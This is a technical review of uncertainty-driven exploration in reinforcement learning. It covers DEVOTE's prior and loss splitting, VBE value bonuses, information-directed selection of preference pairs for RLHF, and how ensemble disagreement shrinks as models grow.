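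They compared the priors on eight standard regression datasets, hiding the middle third of one input's values during training. The first score is the AUROC for telling familiar inputs from hidden ones that the model predicted badly, and the second is the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error. Both are averages over the datasets.

| Ensemble | AUROC | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
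| No prior, resampled data | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Random ReLU network as prior | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine prior, $\ell = 0.5$ | 0.802 | 0.191 |
| Cosine prior, $\ell = 0.25$ | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The cosine priors were best at recognising the gap, but the ensemble without priors was best at ranking errors. Recognising the gap probably matters more for exploration. The ranking score also depends on errors near the data, which may come from noise or poorly learned features, and DEVOTE's uncertainty accounts for neither.

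### How the prior disturbs the reward

The second problem appears only with delayed rewards. If the prediction is $f + g$, rearranging the temporal-difference loss shows that the trainable part $f$ learns from an altered reward:

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\,g(s',a',z) - g(s,a,z).$$

Suppose an episode has two steps with no reward, $\gamma = 1$, and the prior is 1 at the first step and −2 at the second. The altered rewards are then −2 − 1 = −3 and 0 + 2 = 2. They sum to −1, so $f$ should learn −1 at the first step, and adding the prior of 1 gives the correct value of 0. The method therefore works if $f$ learns perfectly, but $f$ has to learn from rewards of −3 and 2 in a task where every true reward is 0. With a real network and thousands of steps, errors in fitting these large numbers enter later targets and spread.

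DEVOTE avoids this by splitting the prediction into four parts. A base network $b$ estimates the value of the task, a corrector $c$ learns to cancel the prior $g$, and a third network $h$ carries uncertainty back from later states. Each trainable part has its own loss:

$$\big(r + \gamma\,b(s',a') - b(s,a)\big)^2,$$
$$\big(g(s,a,z) + c(s,a,z)\big)^2,$$
$$\big(\gamma\,(g + c + h)(s',a',z) - h(s,a,z)\big)^2.$$

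The networks on the $s'$ side are slowly updated copies. The real reward appears only in the first loss and the prior only in the other two. Three times the sum of these losses is an upper bound on the original loss. If the networks are flexible enough, the solution that minimises the sum also minimises the original loss for the same targets. A solution that minimises the original loss may not minimise the sum, because the original loss constrains only the total of the four parts, so an error in one part can cancel an error in another.

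In the corridor, $g + c$ is close to zero in every room because the corrector has learned to cancel the prior over a hundred visits, but it remains large for opening the door. The third network learns the discounted sum of $g + c$ along the agent's path, so its uncertainty estimate at the entrance includes the uncertainty about opening the door.

To test the split, the team froze a partly trained agent on the pole-balancing task and estimated the value of its actions. With the original loss, uncertainty was about equally large in familiar and unfamiliar states. With separate losses, it was low in familiar states and high in unfamiliar ones, and the estimated values were closer to the returns from simulated runs. On a simulated running robot, the split improved the uncertainty estimates only for length scales of 2.5 or more.

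The final agent changes the third loss to pass back the absolute size $|g + c|$, because signed leftovers of 1 and −1 on consecutive steps would nearly cancel even though both steps are new. The change improved exploration, but it makes the method a novelty bonus rather than a draw from a posterior. DEVOTE adds the bonus to the base value, much as UCB does. It trains one policy to maximise the sum and another to maximise the base value alone. The first policy collects all the data.

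Like random network distillation, the corrector never uses the rewards, so the agent may stop exploring an action too early if its reward is noisy. The team tested only reward formulas without randomness, so the experiments don't measure how much this matters.

### A target that keeps moving

The third cause is that the agent's goal changes as it explores. Once the agent has explored one part of a maze, the bonus moves to another part, and the networks must learn new targets. Networks trained for a long time on changing targets can lose the ability to adapt, and many of their units can stop activating.

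DEVOTE counters this with soft resets. Every 250,000 steps, it replaces the weights $\theta$ of the third network and the exploring policy with

$$(1-\lambda)\,\theta + \lambda\,\theta_0,$$

where $\theta_0$ is a new set of random weights and $\lambda = 0.5$. The base network keeps what it has learned about the task. In a U-shaped maze with resets every 50,000 steps, stronger resets led to much wider exploration, whereas an agent without them stayed in the first arm. Unresponsive units are only part of the explanation, because a moderate reset removed nearly all of them and the agent still explored too little.

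Diaz-Bone and colleagues then ran five tasks with five random seeds each. Three of the tasks had no reward, so the score was the share of possible states the agent visited. DEVOTE visited more states than every other method in a spiral maze and on the running robot, and it matched the best of them on a grid like Osband and colleagues' with $N = 50$. The Thompson sampling ensemble with ordinary priors did well in the maze but hardly helped on the robot or the grid. Random network distillation helped on those two tasks but failed in the maze.

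The other two tasks had a misleading reward. In one, a four-legged robot earned points for moving towards a goal, but a wall blocked the direct route. In the other, a robot arm earned points for lifting a cube but had to discover where to put it. DEVOTE earned the most points in both. An agent using random network distillation also learned to get round the wall, but with the cube it explored less than an agent with no exploration bonus.

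The team tuned the length scale separately for each task, trying four values and choosing 1 for the spiral maze and 7.5 for the running robot. This gives DEVOTE an advantage unless the other methods' priors received similar tuning. In a new task, an agent would also have to use trials to tune the length scale. When the team removed one component at a time, resets mattered most in the maze, while the prior and separate losses mattered more on the running robot. This suggests that none of the three problems alone explains the earlier failures.

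### Learning a function whose answer is known

Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar design by a different route. Their method, VBE, draws several random networks $f_i$ and treats each as the value function of an imaginary task. The reward in that task must then be

$$r_i = f_i(s,a) - \gamma\,f_i(s',a'),$$

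which is the disturbance in DEVOTE's altered reward with its sign reversed. They prove that, for a fixed policy, these rewards do have $f_i$ as their value function. A second network $\hat f_i$ learns the imaginary task by temporal-difference learning. Since the correct answer is known, the agent can measure the error at any action, including one it has never tried, and use the largest as its bonus:

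$$b(s,a) = \max_i\,\big|\hat f_i(s,a) - f_i(s,a)\big|.$$

Training $\hat f_i$ to copy $f_i$ directly would be simpler, but the network's error at the corridor's entrance would disappear after enough visits, even if the door were still closed. With temporal-difference learning, the target in the last room includes the network's wrong guess about opening the door, and that error passes back to the entrance. In a grid with 1,275 reachable cells and no reward, the direct version explored less than VBE, which visited every cell even with only one random function.

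In Wahab and colleagues' experiments, bootstrapped DQN with priors covered grids of size 30 and 35 but no larger ones within 10,000 episodes. This is compatible with its success at $N = 60$ in 2018, because Osband and colleagues allowed up to 500,000 episodes and required the agent to find only the rewarded path, not visit every cell.

Like Diaz-Bone and colleagues, Wahab and colleagues see a problem in mixing the prior with the reward. In bootstrapped DQN, multiplying the prior by a factor $c$ to increase exploration also multiplies the variance it adds to the targets by $c^2$. Their method, VBE, learns its exploration bonus separately and applies $c$ only when choosing an action. It updates one random function per step, which roughly doubles the computation of the agent it is added to.

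VBE learned fastest in four small classic tasks. On six Atari games, with three runs each, it beat bootstrapped DQN every time. It was about level with random network distillation on *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Qbert*, and slightly behind it on *Pitfall*. No method did well on *Private Eye*. There is no proof that the bonus fades to zero when the policy keeps changing, although it did in the VBE experiments. Diaz-Bone and colleagues used the same grid size and number of steps but did not include VBE in their comparison.

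### Choosing which responses people compare

Developers of language models often train a reward model as a surrogate for human preferences. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose one, and the reward model learns to score the chosen response higher than the other. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Deciding which two responses to show is also a bandit problem, with the prompt as the situation and a human choice as the outcome of each trial.

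*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used an epistemic neural network as the reward model and picked responses by sampling from it twice, a method called double Thompson sampling. The agent needed far fewer human choices, but the language model that wrote the responses stayed the same.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues update both models as the choices arrive. They start from Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters, and build the reward model on a copy of it. A small network on top, called a head, gives the main score. The ensemble has 100 members, each the sum of a fixed random head, which serves as a prior function, and a trainable head. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

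For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Each ensemble member $Z$ gives its own probability $p_Z$ that a person would prefer response $Y$ to response $Y'$, and the program shows the pair with the largest variance:

$$\arg\max_{Y,\,Y'}\;\mathrm{Var}_Z\big[p_Z(Y \succ Y')\big].$$

This variance distinguishes ignorance from noise in people's choices. If every member gives a probability of 0.5, they agree that people are divided, and the variance is zero. If half the members give 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.16 and a human choice would be informative. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, disagreement was highest for the pair "positive" and "Neutral" and lowest for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

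Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of collecting and using the choices:

| Method | When the models train | Which responses it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all choices are in | Random, from the original model |
| Periodic | From scratch every 25,600 choices | Random, from the latest model |
| Online | After every 64 choices | Two at random out of 16 |
| Information-directed | After every 64 choices | The most disputed pair out of 16 |

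They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method with 200,000.

Only part of that tenfold saving comes from modelling uncertainty. Unlike the offline method, the information-directed method also trains continuously and adds a small positive number to each training signal, without which online training eventually broke down. The online method does both of these things too, so comparing it with the information-directed method is the fairest test of the ensemble. The information-directed method still came out ahead, but by less than tenfold.

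They also project that one million choices would match a billion offline ones, a thousandfold reduction. They make this projection by fitting the curve $1 - 0.5(n/a)^{-b}$ to each method's results, where $n$ is the number of choices. For the offline method, they extend the curve to 5,000 times as many choices as the experiment used.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger language model, simulated human choices in these experiments and judged the final responses, with no people taking part. It had been trained on real human choices. The simulator turned scores into choices with the same formula that the reward model trained in the experiments assumes, so the noise matched that model's assumptions exactly. Real people disagree with one another and change their minds in ways that no single score explains, and some of that disagreement could show up as epistemic uncertainty in the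 ensemble.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested similar ensembles of small heads on a frozen language model, again with a language model as the judge. They took candidate responses from 30 language models and compared several rules for choosing which pair to judge. One rule, like Asghari and colleagues', selected pairs by uncertainty alone. Two new rules favored pairs likely to differ greatly in quality. The first draws two functions from the ensemble and picks the best response under one and the worst under the other. The second picks the pair with the largest optimistic estimate of the gap in quality.

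The two new rules gave the best results overall, both for reward models and for language models trained on the data. They matched or beat fixed selection rules with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. The pair that is most informative for the reward model isn't necessarily the best training example for a language model. This conflict may be smaller in Asghari and colleagues' design because, although their language model also trains on the chosen pairs, most of its training pairs combine a response that the reward model scored high with one it scored low.

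### Does disagreement disappear in large models?

These methods rely on ensemble members continuing to disagree where data are lacking. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that they disagree less as networks grow. He trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits, varying the width of the networks, and tested them on new digits and on pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data. He measured disagreement as mutual information, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty when total uncertainty is measured by entropy.

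| Width | Accuracy on digits | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | AUROC for detecting clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 97.97% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×8 | 98.53% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| ×128 | 98.50% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

The wider networks disagreed half as much on clothing, though they had learned nothing about it. But disagreement on digits fell even faster, so the ratio of clothing to digit disagreement grew from about 6 to 11, and the ensembles became slightly better at telling clothing from digits. A UCB agent could correct a uniform fall in disagreement by increasing its bonus, but this would not correct a change in the ranking. Kirsch reports that others have found such a change on colour photographs.

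His explanation starts with an ensemble of ensembles, where each member is the average of many networks. These averages are nearly equal, so the members hardly disagree. A wide network may do something similar internally, since each layer adds up the outputs of many units. To test this, he extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide network by masking some of its weights. They disagreed more than an ordinary ensemble of that width on digits (0.015 against 0.010) but less on clothing (0.086 against 0.114), which only weakly supports the idea.

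Kirsch also suggests that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function, but this holds only if their random starting functions are negligible. Otherwise, by the earlier formula for trained wide networks, an ordinary ensemble keeps its full variance at inputs unrelated to the data.

Size isn't the only possible cause. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found the same near-agreement in ordinary-sized networks trained on graph data. The networks had different weights but computed almost the same function, even on shifted data where their errors grew. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves for a linear model that disagreement away from the data depends on the scale of the starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the variance, regardless of what the agent has learned.

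Some of the fall may be justified, because larger models also make smaller errors. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits a language model's avoidable error into a visible part, which disappears when several models pool their predictions, and an invisible part, which the models share. Both shrink as models grow, but the visible part shrinks more slowly. In one family of models, the fitted curves imply that a model ten times as large has 31% less visible error and 42% less invisible error.

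Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of the models' error rather than collapsing relative to it. The exact share depends on an imprecise estimate of how predictable text is in principle. The models also predicted ordinary text chosen by others, so the result doesn't show how disagreement behaves on responses that an agent has selected for their high scores.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained models that shared the first part of their training and then separated. The later they separated, the less they disagreed. This is a concern for Asghari and colleagues' reward model, whose 100 members share the whole nine-billion-parameter network and differ only in their heads. If that network gives two responses the same features, each head scores them equally, as a Bayesian output layer would, so the program has no reason to ask a person which is better.

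Prior functions protect against part of the problem. Each of the 100 ensemble members has its own prior function, while the ensembles that Kirsch and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied had none. The heads' predictions should therefore continue to differ on responses with unfamiliar features, however large the shared network is. But these differences can't capture uncertainty about the features themselves.
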